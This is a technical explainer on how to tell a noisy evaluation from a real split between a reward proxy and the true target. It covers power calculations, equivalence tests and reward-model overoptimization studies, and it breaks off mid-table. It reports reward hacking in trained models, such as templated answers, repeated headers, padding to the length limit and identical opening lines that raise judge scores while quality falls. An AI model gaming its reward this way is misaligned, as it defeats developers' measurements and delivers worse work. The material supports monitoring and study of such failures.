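# Telling an Underpowered Measurement from a Real Split Between a Training Proxy and Its Target

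## What a gap between proxy and target can mean

Developers train a machine-learning model by adjusting it in many small steps to raise some number. The training program computes this number over and over, so it has to be easy to compute. What the developer wants from the model, such as correct answers to new questions or code that works, usually takes more work to check. Training therefore uses a stand-in, the proxy, and the developer measures the real objective, the target, only occasionally.

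For language models, the proxy is often the score from a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Training raises the average score. The developer periodically saves a copy of the model (a checkpoint) and tests it on a held-out set, which contains questions not used for training or for choosing among checkpoints.

Suppose the reward score rises between two checkpoints while measured accuracy on the held-out questions stays flat. Training may have begun to raise the score in ways that don't make answers more correct, or accuracy may have risen but the test had too few questions to show it. The two cases look the same on a plot. In the first case, the developer should stop the run or repair the reward model; in the second, the run is fine and the test needs more questions.

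For example, a developer tests two checkpoints on the same 100 held-out questions. Across all questions of this kind, the earlier checkpoint would get 60% right and the later one 63%, so the run is healthy and the true gain is 3 points. Between the checkpoints, 9% of answers go from wrong to right and 6% go from right to wrong. The developer sees only the results on the 100 questions.

### A target that falls and a target that stops following

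Divergence is a real change in which the proxy improves and the target does not keep up. It is strong when the target falls, and weak when the target stops improving with the proxy. The distinction comes from El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*. They study mathematically the old observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. They define the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and examine what happens to the goal as one selects more strictly for high values of the measure.

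Whether selecting harder on a proxy helps or harms the goal depends on how often the discrepancy between them takes extreme values. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponentially distributed, the expected goal rises and then levels off, so further selection doesn't help but does no harm. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, the expected goal rises and then drops sharply. If the goal and discrepancy both follow normal distributions, the expected goal keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze selection from a fixed set of options and mostly assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. A training run satisfies neither condition exactly, so their results show which patterns are possible but can't be used to forecast a given run.

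Strong divergence is easier to establish than weak divergence because it only requires showing that the target fell. Weak divergence requires a forecast of how much the target should have risen, because a flat target counts as a failure to follow the proxy only if a rise was expected. In the normal case above, for instance, the goal rises by 1/(1 + ε²) for each unit increase in the measure, where ε² is the variance of the discrepancy divided by the variance of the goal. If the two variances are equal, the goal always gains half a unit per unit of the measure, so the gap between them keeps growing even though their relationship has not changed.

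The developer in the example might base the forecast on earlier progress in the same run. If accuracy rose 6 points while the reward score rose 1.6, then at the same rate a further 0.8 of reward should come with about 3 more points of accuracy. This forecast is unreliable, partly because accuracy gains often shrink for harmless reasons, such as the model already answering the easy questions correctly. The forecast is also subject to chance error. A lucky accuracy score at the middle checkpoint inflates both the earlier gain and the forecast based on it, and makes the later gain look too small. Luck at that one checkpoint can therefore be enough to make accuracy appear to have stopped rising with reward.

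### Why the gap needs a scale and a baseline

Subtracting the target from the proxy is not a reliable way to track the gap between them, because the units of a reward score are arbitrary. In the example, the reward score gains 0.8 and accuracy gains 3 points, so the difference is −2.2. Multiplying every reward score by ten changes no ranking of answers, but the proxy then gains 8 and the difference becomes +5.

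*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) therefore defines the gap only for rewards with a declared common scale. In the example, one workable scale is the probability that an answer is correct. The developer grades a sample of answers from the baseline checkpoint, records how often answers at each reward level are correct, and uses that record to convert later scores into probabilities. If the converted reward rises from 60% to 66% while measured accuracy rises from 60% to 63%, the proxy has gained 6 points and the target 3, so the gap is 3 points. When the proxy is a verifier's pass rate, both quantities are already percentages, but a one-point gain on easy training tasks may not be equivalent to a one-point gain on harder held-out tasks.

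The baseline matters as much as the scale. A proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant shows a gap at every checkpoint, and still ranks every answer correctly. Wahi separates this kind of miscalibration from damage done by optimization by subtracting the gap that existed before optimization began:

gap = (proxy now − proxy at baseline) − (target now − target at baseline)

The same 3-point gap between proxy and target can arise when the proxy gains 6 points and the target gains 3, when the proxy gains 3 and the target doesn't change, or when the proxy gains 1 and the target loses 2. Only the last case is strong divergence, and the first may need no action. A report of the gap should therefore also give the change in each measure.

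Sometimes the cause of a gap shows that the split is real even when the measurements are inconclusive. Wahi describes a production system in which a rewritten prompt raised the pass rate for one quality, as judged by another model, from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A flat target alone would be weak evidence of a real split, but the rewritten prompt could be read, and it now used the judge's preferred vocabulary. Most training runs produce nothing this easy to interpret, so the developer has to rely on the measurements.

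### How far a score moves by chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The test score estimates the score on that population, and another draw would have given another estimate. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of this chance error. For n independent questions marked right or wrong, with a fraction p right,

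SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of a 60% score on 100 questions is 4.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 50% to 70%. The 95% describes the procedure: over many valid uses, 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true value.

For two scores from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which in the example is 6.9 points. That figure is needlessly large when both checkpoints answer the same questions. A hard question is hard for both, so much of the luck in the draw cancels once the developer compares the checkpoints question by question. This is a paired comparison. Let d be the change on one question: +1 if the answer went from wrong to right, −1 if it went from right to wrong, 0 if nothing changed. Then

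SE of the gain = √( Var(d) / n ), with Var(d) = q − δ²

where q is the fraction of answers that changed and δ is the average gain. (The variance takes this form because d² equals 1 for every changed answer and 0 for every other.) In the example q = 0.15 and δ = 0.03, so the variance is 0.1491 and the standard error is √(0.1491/100), or about 3.9 points. An unpaired test would need a little over three times as many questions to match it.

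The formula assumes that the questions are independent. When several questions share a passage, a model that misreads the passage may miss all of them, so the test provides less information than the same number of independent questions would. On the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP, Miller found that accounting for this dependence raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

More questions reduce chance error only. If the held-out questions measure the wrong thing, a large set measures the wrong thing precisely.

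### What 100 questions can detect

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when that effect is present. The usual test for a difference is two-sided at the 5% level. It calls a gain or loss significant when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time if there is no true change. A true gain of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass only about half the time, because the estimate falls below the truth as often as above it. For an 80% chance of passing, the true gain has to sit another 0.84 standard errors higher. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is therefore

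MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SE

and, turned round, the number of questions needed to detect a gain of δ is

n ≈ 2.8² × Var(d) / δ²

With 100 questions, the minimum detectable effect is about 11 points, nearly four times the actual gain. Detecting a 3-point gain takes about 1,300 questions. Miller's worked example gives 969 questions for the same 3 points because he assumes a variance of 1/9 (about 0.111) per question, compared with 0.149 here.

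| Questions | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Chance that a true 3-point gain shows as no rise | Power to detect the 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 10.8 | 22% | 12% |
| 300 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 9% | 27% |
| 500 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 4% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 0.7% | 69% |
| 1,300 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.3% | 80% |

The fourth column matters for an obvious monitoring rule, which is to raise an alarm when the proxy rises and the target does not. The run in the example is healthy, but its true gain is only 0.78 standard errors above zero. Under a normal approximation, the measured gain falls below zero about 22% of the time, so the rule raises a false alarm in more than one check out of five. An exact count of the possible outcomes gives about 18% for a fall in the measured score and 26% if ties are included. These figures are for a single check, and a monitor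 that tests every checkpoint is more likely to raise a false alarm at some point in the run.

The probability that such an alarm is correct depends on how common real losses are. The rule fires 78% of the time on a run that truly lost 3 points. If one in ten checked runs has lost 3 points and the rest are healthy, only about 28% of the alarms are correct.

A stricter rule, which waits for a statistically significant fall, wrongly flags the healthy run only about 0.3% of the time, but it catches a true loss of 3 points only 12% of the time. The standard significance test for right-or-wrong answers to the same questions is McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that improved with the number that got worse and ignores the rest. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which compares evaluations, uses an exact form of the test when fewer than 25 answers have changed. About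 15 change in the example, and with 15 the exact test requires at least 12 to change in the same direction, a net swing of 9 points.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, also found low statistical power across published language research. In their illustration, two models differ by 2 points and disagree on 10% of the questions. McNemar's test has a power of about 25% with 500 questions and nearly 80% with 2,000. For MRPC, a paraphrase task with 1,725 items in the widely used GLUE benchmark suite, they estimated a minimum detectable effect of 1.62 points, while the average improvement that papers claimed was 0.63 points.

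Low power also inflates the differences that reach significance. In the 500-question illustration, they overstate the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. In the 100-question example, no gain below about 7.6 points can reach significance, so every significant gain is at least two and a half times the true gain of 3 points. A developer who trusted such a gain would forecast far too steep a rise for the next checkpoint, and would probably mistake the next accurate result for weak divergence.

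Small samples are hard to avoid in agent benchmarks because each item is a long task and items are scarce. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a comparison in which one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 after a single run. When she ran five tasks three times per configuration, the lead shrank to 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. An earlier advantage of 0.300 on one task disappeared. She also cites a study of 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

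Even a large test set can leave small gaps between models unresolved. Chandrahas compared nine models' published scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, he found that three of the eight gaps between neighboring ranks, each between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not significant. He had only total scores, so a paired analysis of the models' answers to each question might well separate some of them.

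When new questions are hard to come by, the developer can sample several answers to each existing one. This averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the randomness in which questions were chosen. In Miller's illustration with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. On the same assumptions, sampling more answers could not lower it below about 6.6. Miller advises against making the answers less random by lowering the model's sampling temperature, because this changes the behavior under test and can even increase the variation between questions.

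A power calculation has to start from an effect that matters, such as the forecast gain or the smallest harmful loss. Card and colleagues warn against using the effect just observed. If the observed gain is zero, the calculated power is 5%, the test's false-positive rate, however many questions the test contains, so every flat result would look underpowered.

### Why a flat result does not show that nothing changed

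A developer wary of false alarms can make the reverse mistake of reporting that the target held steady because a test found no significant change. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this inference among common errors. The P value is the probability of data at least this far from what the hypothesis predicts, if the hypothesis and everything else in the statistical model are true. A large P value means that the data would be unremarkable if nothing had changed, but they might be equally unremarkable if a great deal had changed. Greenland and colleagues write that in a small study even large effects may be "drowned in noise".

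With 100 questions and a measured change of exactly zero, the p-value is 1, the highest possible value. The 95% interval runs from −7.6 to +7.6 points, so the result is compatible with either a 7-point loss or a 7-point gain.

The error is old and common. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* (2024) cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the claim of equivalence rested on a non-significant test for a difference. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, says around half of research papers make this mistake.

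Statisticians can support a claim of no important change with an equivalence test. Lakens (2017) explains the method in *Equivalence Tests*. The researcher states the smallest effect of interest, then tries to reject effects at least that large, using one one-sided test for increases and another for decreases. If both tests reject, any remaining effect is too small to matter. Halsey gives an invented example about heart rate in deer, where a difference under 10 beats a minute has no biological meaning. In one version, the two tests give P values of 0.003 and 0.01, and the researcher can conclude that any difference is smaller than 10 beats a minute. In another, they give 0.003 and 0.437, so a meaningful decrease remains possible and the study is inconclusive. An ordinary test on the second version's data gives P = 0.245, which many researchers would report as no difference.

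Someone watching a training run has no reason to rule out large gains, so they need only the half of the procedure that tests for losses. In medicine this is called a non-inferiority test, and it checks whether a new treatment could be worse than the standard one by more than a stated margin.

### Reading the interval against a harm margin

The corresponding quantity for a training run is the harm margin, m, the smallest loss on the target that would justify acting. The developer fixes m before seeing the data. Let the 95% confidence interval for the target's change run from L to U. If the proxy has risen, the position of this interval determines the verdict. The examples use m = 3 points.

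| Verdict | Position of the interval | Example (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence shown | U below 0, L at or below −m | −6.0 to −1.0 |
| Harmful loss ruled out | L above −m, U at or above 0 | −1.5 to +2.7 |
| Inconclusive | L at or below −m, U at or above 0 | −7.6 to +7.6 |
| Real but immaterial loss | L above −m, U below 0 | −1.8 to −0.2 |

In the inconclusive case, the data are compatible with both a harmful loss and no loss. Jarmak likewise says that an agent evaluation should give no verdict if its design cannot resolve the difference the decision depends on.

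Under this rule, the 100-question test usually can't give a verdict, but the developer at least learns that it can't. Even when the measured gain equals the true 3 points, the interval runs from −4.6 to +10.6, which includes a harmful loss. On the healthy run, the test rules out a harmful loss about 34% of the time and is inconclusive in nearly all other cases. If the target has not moved, the test is inconclusive about 86% of the time. With 1,300 questions, the test rules out a harmful loss almost always on the healthy run and about 80% of the time when the target has not moved. It also detects divergence about 80% of the time when the true loss is 3 points.

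The table's top row departs from medical practice. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017), in *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations*, applied the CONSORT guidelines, the standard rules for reporting clinical trials, to 182 non-inferiority comparisons in leading journals. In 15 of them, the new treatment was significantly worse, but the result counted as inconclusive because the interval still contained losses smaller than the margin. Only four counted as showing inferiority, which requires the whole interval to lie beyond the margin. Aberegg and colleagues argue that these conventions favor the new treatment. In monitoring, the same conventions would favor the training run. So the rule above reports a loss as soon as the interval excludes zero, but establishes harm only once U also lies below −m.

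The last row covers a result that belongs under two headings, because the target fell but by too little to act on. Aberegg and colleagues found three such cases among their 182, each officially "noninferior" while significantly worse. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* (2014) points out that this outcome needs a very narrow interval. In the example, it has to be narrower than the 3-point margin, which takes more than about 2,500 questions. With 10,000 questions and a measured loss of 1 point, the interval runs from about −1.8 to −0.2. The verdict should state both that the target fell and that a harmful loss has been ruled out. Reporting only "harmful loss ruled out" would conceal a real decline that might continue, and reporting only "divergence shown" would halt a run over a loss the developer had decided in advance to tolerate.

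The 95% interval is a convention. Halsey notes that two one-sided tests at the 5% level correspond to a 90% interval, which requires fewer questions to reach a verdict but leads to more errors. The level needs to be fixed in advance for the same reason as the margin. In five of the trials that Aberegg and colleagues examined, replacing a laxer threshold with the standard one changed the interpretation of the result, each time against the new treatment.

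A run that passes this test may still be diverging weakly, because the target may have stopped rising without falling. To check for this, the developer replaces the rule's zero with the forecast gain and checks whether the whole interval lies below it. With 1,300 questions and a measured change of zero, the interval extends up to 2.1 points, which excludes a forecast gain of 3. But the forecast is uncertain too. If its standard error is 1 point and its error is independent of the measurement error, the combined standard error is about 1.5 points, and a shortfall of 3 points is barely significant. With 100 questions and the same measured change, the interval extends up to 7.6 points, so the developer couldn't show that the target had fallen behind any forecast gain smaller than that.

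## When the split is real: reward scores that rise while quality falls

Noise matters much less when the target is easy to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) designed an experiment at OpenAI around this fact, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They defined the target as the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. The gold model also replaced people in choosing the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

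They then raised the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling has the language model write n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

For both methods, they plotted the gold score against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance between the optimized model and its starting point. To get this distance, they took the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the optimized model's answers. For best-of-n the distance equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives 5.9 and choosing from 60,000 gives 10.

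### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues set the starting model's average score to zero and wrote d for the square root of the KL distance. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β log d)

α determines the early gain, and β determines how strongly further optimization erodes it. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d. Larger proxies and more training labels gave higher gold scores and less erosion. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

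Measuring these curves with human graders would have been very expensive. If people prefer one checkpoint's answers to another's 52% of the time, distinguishing that from 50% with 80% power takes about 4,900 comparisons, and a curve needs many such measurements. A reward model can score huge numbers of answers cheaply, and its scores contain no noise from disagreement between graders.

Averaging over many prompts was still essential, because the gold score on a single prompt could seem to collapse or improve depending on which two values of n were compared. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy score of the chosen answer rose from −0.19 at n = 1 to 0.95 at n = 30,000. The gold score was 0.48 at n = 10 ("A sponge"), −0.34 at n = 100 (a tornado), and 0.55 at n = 30,000 (a pothole).

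If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's normal case, the expected gold score would not fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in the average mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

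*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the target, the RL formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the gain in gold score cannot exceed

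σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL distance, M the number of labeled comparisons, σ the spread of gold scores and p the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithmic term, more optimization cannot raise this ceiling, and only more data can. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gain followed the square root of log M closely (R² = 0.992), although log M itself did almost as well (0.990).

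Their test used 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, over a million in all. That nearly eliminates random error from sampling the answers, but not from choosing the prompts. They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers, but did not train any language model against the proxies.

### Medical and science answers graded by two judges

In rubric-based training, a judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on medical prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the proxy judge. Every 20 steps, the proxy judge and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to 1,000 prompts from a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score served as the gold score. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the proxy, so it was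 affordable only for these periodic checks.

The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The proxy score climbed to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak near step 200, to about 46% at step 600. This test used 368 prompts that did not appear in training. Smaller models showed the same pattern:

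| Model size (parameters) | Medical gold score, peak (%) | Medical, steps 400–600 (%) | Science gold score, peak (%) | Science, steps 400–600 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

Yang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these falls, but a rough check is possible. If each prompt's score lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average is at most what it would be if each answer were marked right or wrong. For the 8-billion-parameter model's fall in science, the standard error is therefore at most about 3.6 points, even without comparing scores on the same prompts, and the fall is six times as large. For the 3-point medical fall, the limit is 2 points. Comparing scores prompt by prompt would probably lower it considerably, but the published averages alone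 do not rule out chance.

A flaw in the gold judge might also explain a fall in the gold score. Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias would shift the gold curve up or down without changing its shape. Errors that vary as the answers change could alter the shape, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. At step 600, the proxy judge passed 89.5% of the science criteria and the gold judge passed 46.0%. The opposite disagreement, with the gold judge passing a criterion that the proxy judge failed, occurred only 0.1% of the time. Random grading errors would go in both directions, but a gold judge that was merely stricter would also produce this one-sided pattern.

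Rubric dropout, the remedy tested in the paper, provides further evidence that the split is real. It ignores a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so no single criterion earns a reward every time. With about half the criteria removed, the 8-billion-parameter model's late science score averaged 57.4% instead of 50.4%, while its peak was only 2.3 points higher. The score therefore fell less from its peak, and grading noise would not shrink just because the training reward changed. But the comparison uses only one run of each kind, so it can't rule out differences between runs.

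### Stories rated by a learned judge

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing, which has no correct answers to check against. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. On pairs held out from training, the judge agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They then trained smaller judges on its labels to serve as proxies. To train the language model, they had it write two stories for each prompt, had a proxy pick one, and made the model more likely to write stories like the one picked.

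Raychev and colleagues saved stories written for a fixed set of prompts every 10 steps. They computed separate Elo ratings for each judge from pairwise comparisons between checkpoints. In one run, the language model and the proxy judge each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Between steps 320 and 460, the proxy rating rose from 1808 to 1972 while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502.

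The two ratings have no common scale, but on either one a lead of R points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−R/400)). The later checkpoint should win about 72% of comparisons with the earlier one according to the proxy's ratings, but lose about 85% according to the gold ratings. The ratings therefore moved in opposite directions, which is strong divergence if the gold judge is right.

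The size of the fall is less certain, because Raychev and colleagues ran this training once and give no interval for it. Step 320 was also the run's highest point, so luck may have inflated its rating. Between steps 450 and 460, the gold rating dropped 76 points, while the gold rating of a comparison run with an untrained judge rose 128. If the run had ended at step 450, the fall would have been 226 points instead of 301, which is still much larger than either of those changes.

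Raychev and colleagues explicitly decline to call this a fall in quality as judged by humans. The gold judge was trained on human-written stories, and its agreement with votes on those stories does not show that it rates heavily optimized machine-written stories correctly.

A small follow-up supports their caution. In two settings, they compared stories from models trained by verdict-only judges with stories from models trained by judges that reasoned first. The gold ratings favored the verdict-only side by 135 and 269 points, which implies win rates of about 68% and 82%. A different judge model chose the verdict-only side in 17 of 40 comparisons (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%). The samples are small and the gold ratings are uncertain, but the second judge did not confirm the gold judge's clear preference. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own design, which does not capture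 any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

### Signs that noise does not easily imitate

One low score may be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for a decline that persists over many checkpoints. The developer has to measure the decline from a baseline fixed in advance, because every score after the highest one is lower by definition. Repeated checks on the same prompts are also less informative than they appear, because if the model's style changes in a way that suits those prompts badly, the next ten checkpoints may all share the same error.

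A real decline can also be too slow to show up this way. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, KL distance in RL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows in proportion to the steps. On their RL curve, a run that continues to 1.5 times the steps it took to reach its peak loses only 11% of its peak gain, and one that continues to twice the steps loses 39%. Suppose the peak gain was 10 points of accuracy and 15% of answers change between the two checkpoints. Detecting the 11% loss would take about 10,000 questions, and detecting the 39% loss would take about 780. A monitor with 1,000 questions would probably miss the decline until it was well advanced.

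Another useful sign of a real split is a gap between proxy and target that grows with optimization pressure, because ordinary grading noise should not increase as the proxy score rises. A developer can test for this by training several copies with different limits on how far the model may move from its starting point. Raychev and colleagues did this with five settings, using a judge that gave only verdicts. The loosest limit produced the highest gold rating, 1122, compared with 357 for the tightest. More optimization was still helping over the range they tested, but the rating could peak and then fall in a longer run.

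The comparison must also be made within one training method. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RL used far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain, so the same KL distance meant different amounts of optimization for the two methods.

Repeating a run with different random seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices, can show whether a decline comes from the training setup or from one unusual run. Neither 2026 study repeated the runs that showed the declines described above. Yang and colleagues repeated one dropout experiment, with the 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts. The first run raised the late gold score from 23.2% to 26.2%, but the second scored 23.1%, so the apparent 3-point benefit disappeared.

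The declines across three model sizes and two subjects partly make up for the lack of repeats of the original runs. But all of them relied on the same two judges, so a flaw in the gold judge could have affected every one. A decline that fails to replicate may also be real, because a model has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it, and it may do so under one seed and not another. In that case, repeat runs without a decline would be evidence about the training method, but they would not show that the original decline was false.

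A visible exploit is more specific evidence because it explains why the proxy rose, but it does not establish that the target fell. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. The gold judge either gave the repetition little weight or, like the proxy, failed to detect it. An exploit may also be invisible to someone reading a few answers, especially if it consists of plausible factual errors.

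Of the cases here, the science runs are the best evidence of real divergence. Quality falls by a large amount at all three model sizes, and the answers follow obvious templates. The creative-writing run shows a large fall on one learned scale, and the medical run of the 8-billion-parameter model shows a small fall that would need paired data to confirm. Signs such as templated answers or a fall that repeats across model sizes can make a noisy result more or less believable, but the developer still needs the interval test to rule out a harmful loss in a run that shows none of them.

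### Why a flawed proxy may do no harm

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated environments, where they could calculate the true reward. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second, randomly chosen one, then optimized it with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward was lower at full pressure than at its peak. This share depends on the environments they chose and counts even tiny drops, so it can't serve as a base rate for language models.

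Karwowski and colleagues explain the result geometrically, describing an agent by how often it takes each action in each situation. The achievable sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Optimization first moves through the interior in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn along the face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. A decline is less likely when the proxy is close to the true reward, and more likely when stronger optimization forces more turns. Early agreement between proxy and target is therefore weak evidence that they will still agree after more optimization.

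For language models, the effect of a reward error also depends on which answers get the wrong reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on how fast the true reward grows.

A beneficial error can keep training from settling on mediocre answers. Suppose a model gives the best answer 5% of the time, a mediocre one 45% and a bad one 50%, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.275. In the simplest version of Shang and colleagues' model, training changes an answer's logit, the number from which the model computes its probability, at a rate of

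probability × (reward − average reward)

The rate is 0.05 × 0.725, or about 0.036, for the best answer and 0.45 × 0.225, or about 0.101, for the mediocre one. Training with the correct reward therefore favors the mediocre answer at first and can remain stuck near it for a long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, the average reward falls to 0.05. The best answer's rate then rises to about 0.048, and the mediocre answer's rate becomes negative.

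Errors in the reward are harmful when they give poor answers too high a score. The model may then learn to produce those answers, but Shang and colleagues show that even a modest error can slow the true reward's growth without making it fall. On a plot, the target would look flat while the proxy rose, as it would in an underpowered test.

Reward errors are usually benign when the wrong reward is below the model's initial average reward, because training then tends to make the answer less likely. The exception is when the underrated answer is the best one. Errors on answers that the model almost never gives are also benign, because those answers barely affect training.

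These results come from a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. In experiments with real language models, Shang and colleagues found that measures of reward-model accuracy that account for harm usually predicted final performance better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes weak. A developer therefore can't conclude that performance on the target will fall just from the number of errors in a reward model.

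An error that is harmless now may also become harmful later. Shang and colleagues' guarantee for rare answers covers a fixed length of training, and the maximum probability those answers can have falls exponentially as that length increases. Finding no harm early in a run therefore gives little assurance that none will appear after much more training.

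## When the target only seems flat: falling loss and benchmark scores stuck at zero

The target rose and then fell in the reward-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, but in pretraining it more often seems not to move. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The proxy is the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower loss is better, and it falls so regularly with more parameters, data and computation that developers can use formulas called scaling laws to forecast it from small runs.

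The target is accuracy on benchmark tasks such as arithmetic or programming. As models get larger, the loss keeps falling, but accuracy on some tasks stays at zero, or at the level of guessing, across many model sizes before climbing steeply.

### The claim of emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these jumps. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Accuracy then jumped at about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOPs), in the 13-billion-parameter model. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at about 10²³ FLOPs.

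A flat score can suggest a fault in the training method. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers named the architecture and the next-token objective as possible reasons. PaLM, a later model with the same general design and about eight times as much training compute, beat chance.

Wei and colleagues also recognized that the scoring might partly explain the jumps. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right, and because they could not predict from the loss where a jump would come.

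### Too few attempts to see a rare success

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers measured the models, mainly from the scoring rules but also from the small number of test questions.

A test with n questions can't show a score between 0 and 1/n. If a model's true success rate is s, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is

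(1 − s)ⁿ

With s = 0.1% and 100 attempts, the chance of scoring zero is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. With s = 0.01% it is 99%. A developer who gives 100 attempts to each of two models with these success rates will see two zeros about nine times in ten, and miss a tenfold improvement. The usual standard-error formula also gives a standard error of zero for a score of zero, although true rates up to about 3% are compatible with zero successes in 100 attempts.

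With 3,000 attempts, the better model has a 95% chance of at least one success, but the worse one has a 26% chance, so a single success is only weak evidence of which model produced it. With 10,000 attempts, we expect 10 successes from the better model and 1 from the worse one. The better model gets five or more about 97% of the time, and the worse one about 0.4%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by generating extra arithmetic problems for the GPT-3 family. With the larger test, every model scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task.

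### How all-or-nothing scoring delays the rise

Suppose an answer takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole answer succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Accuracy on whole answers | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 55% |
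| 70% | 2.8% | 6% |
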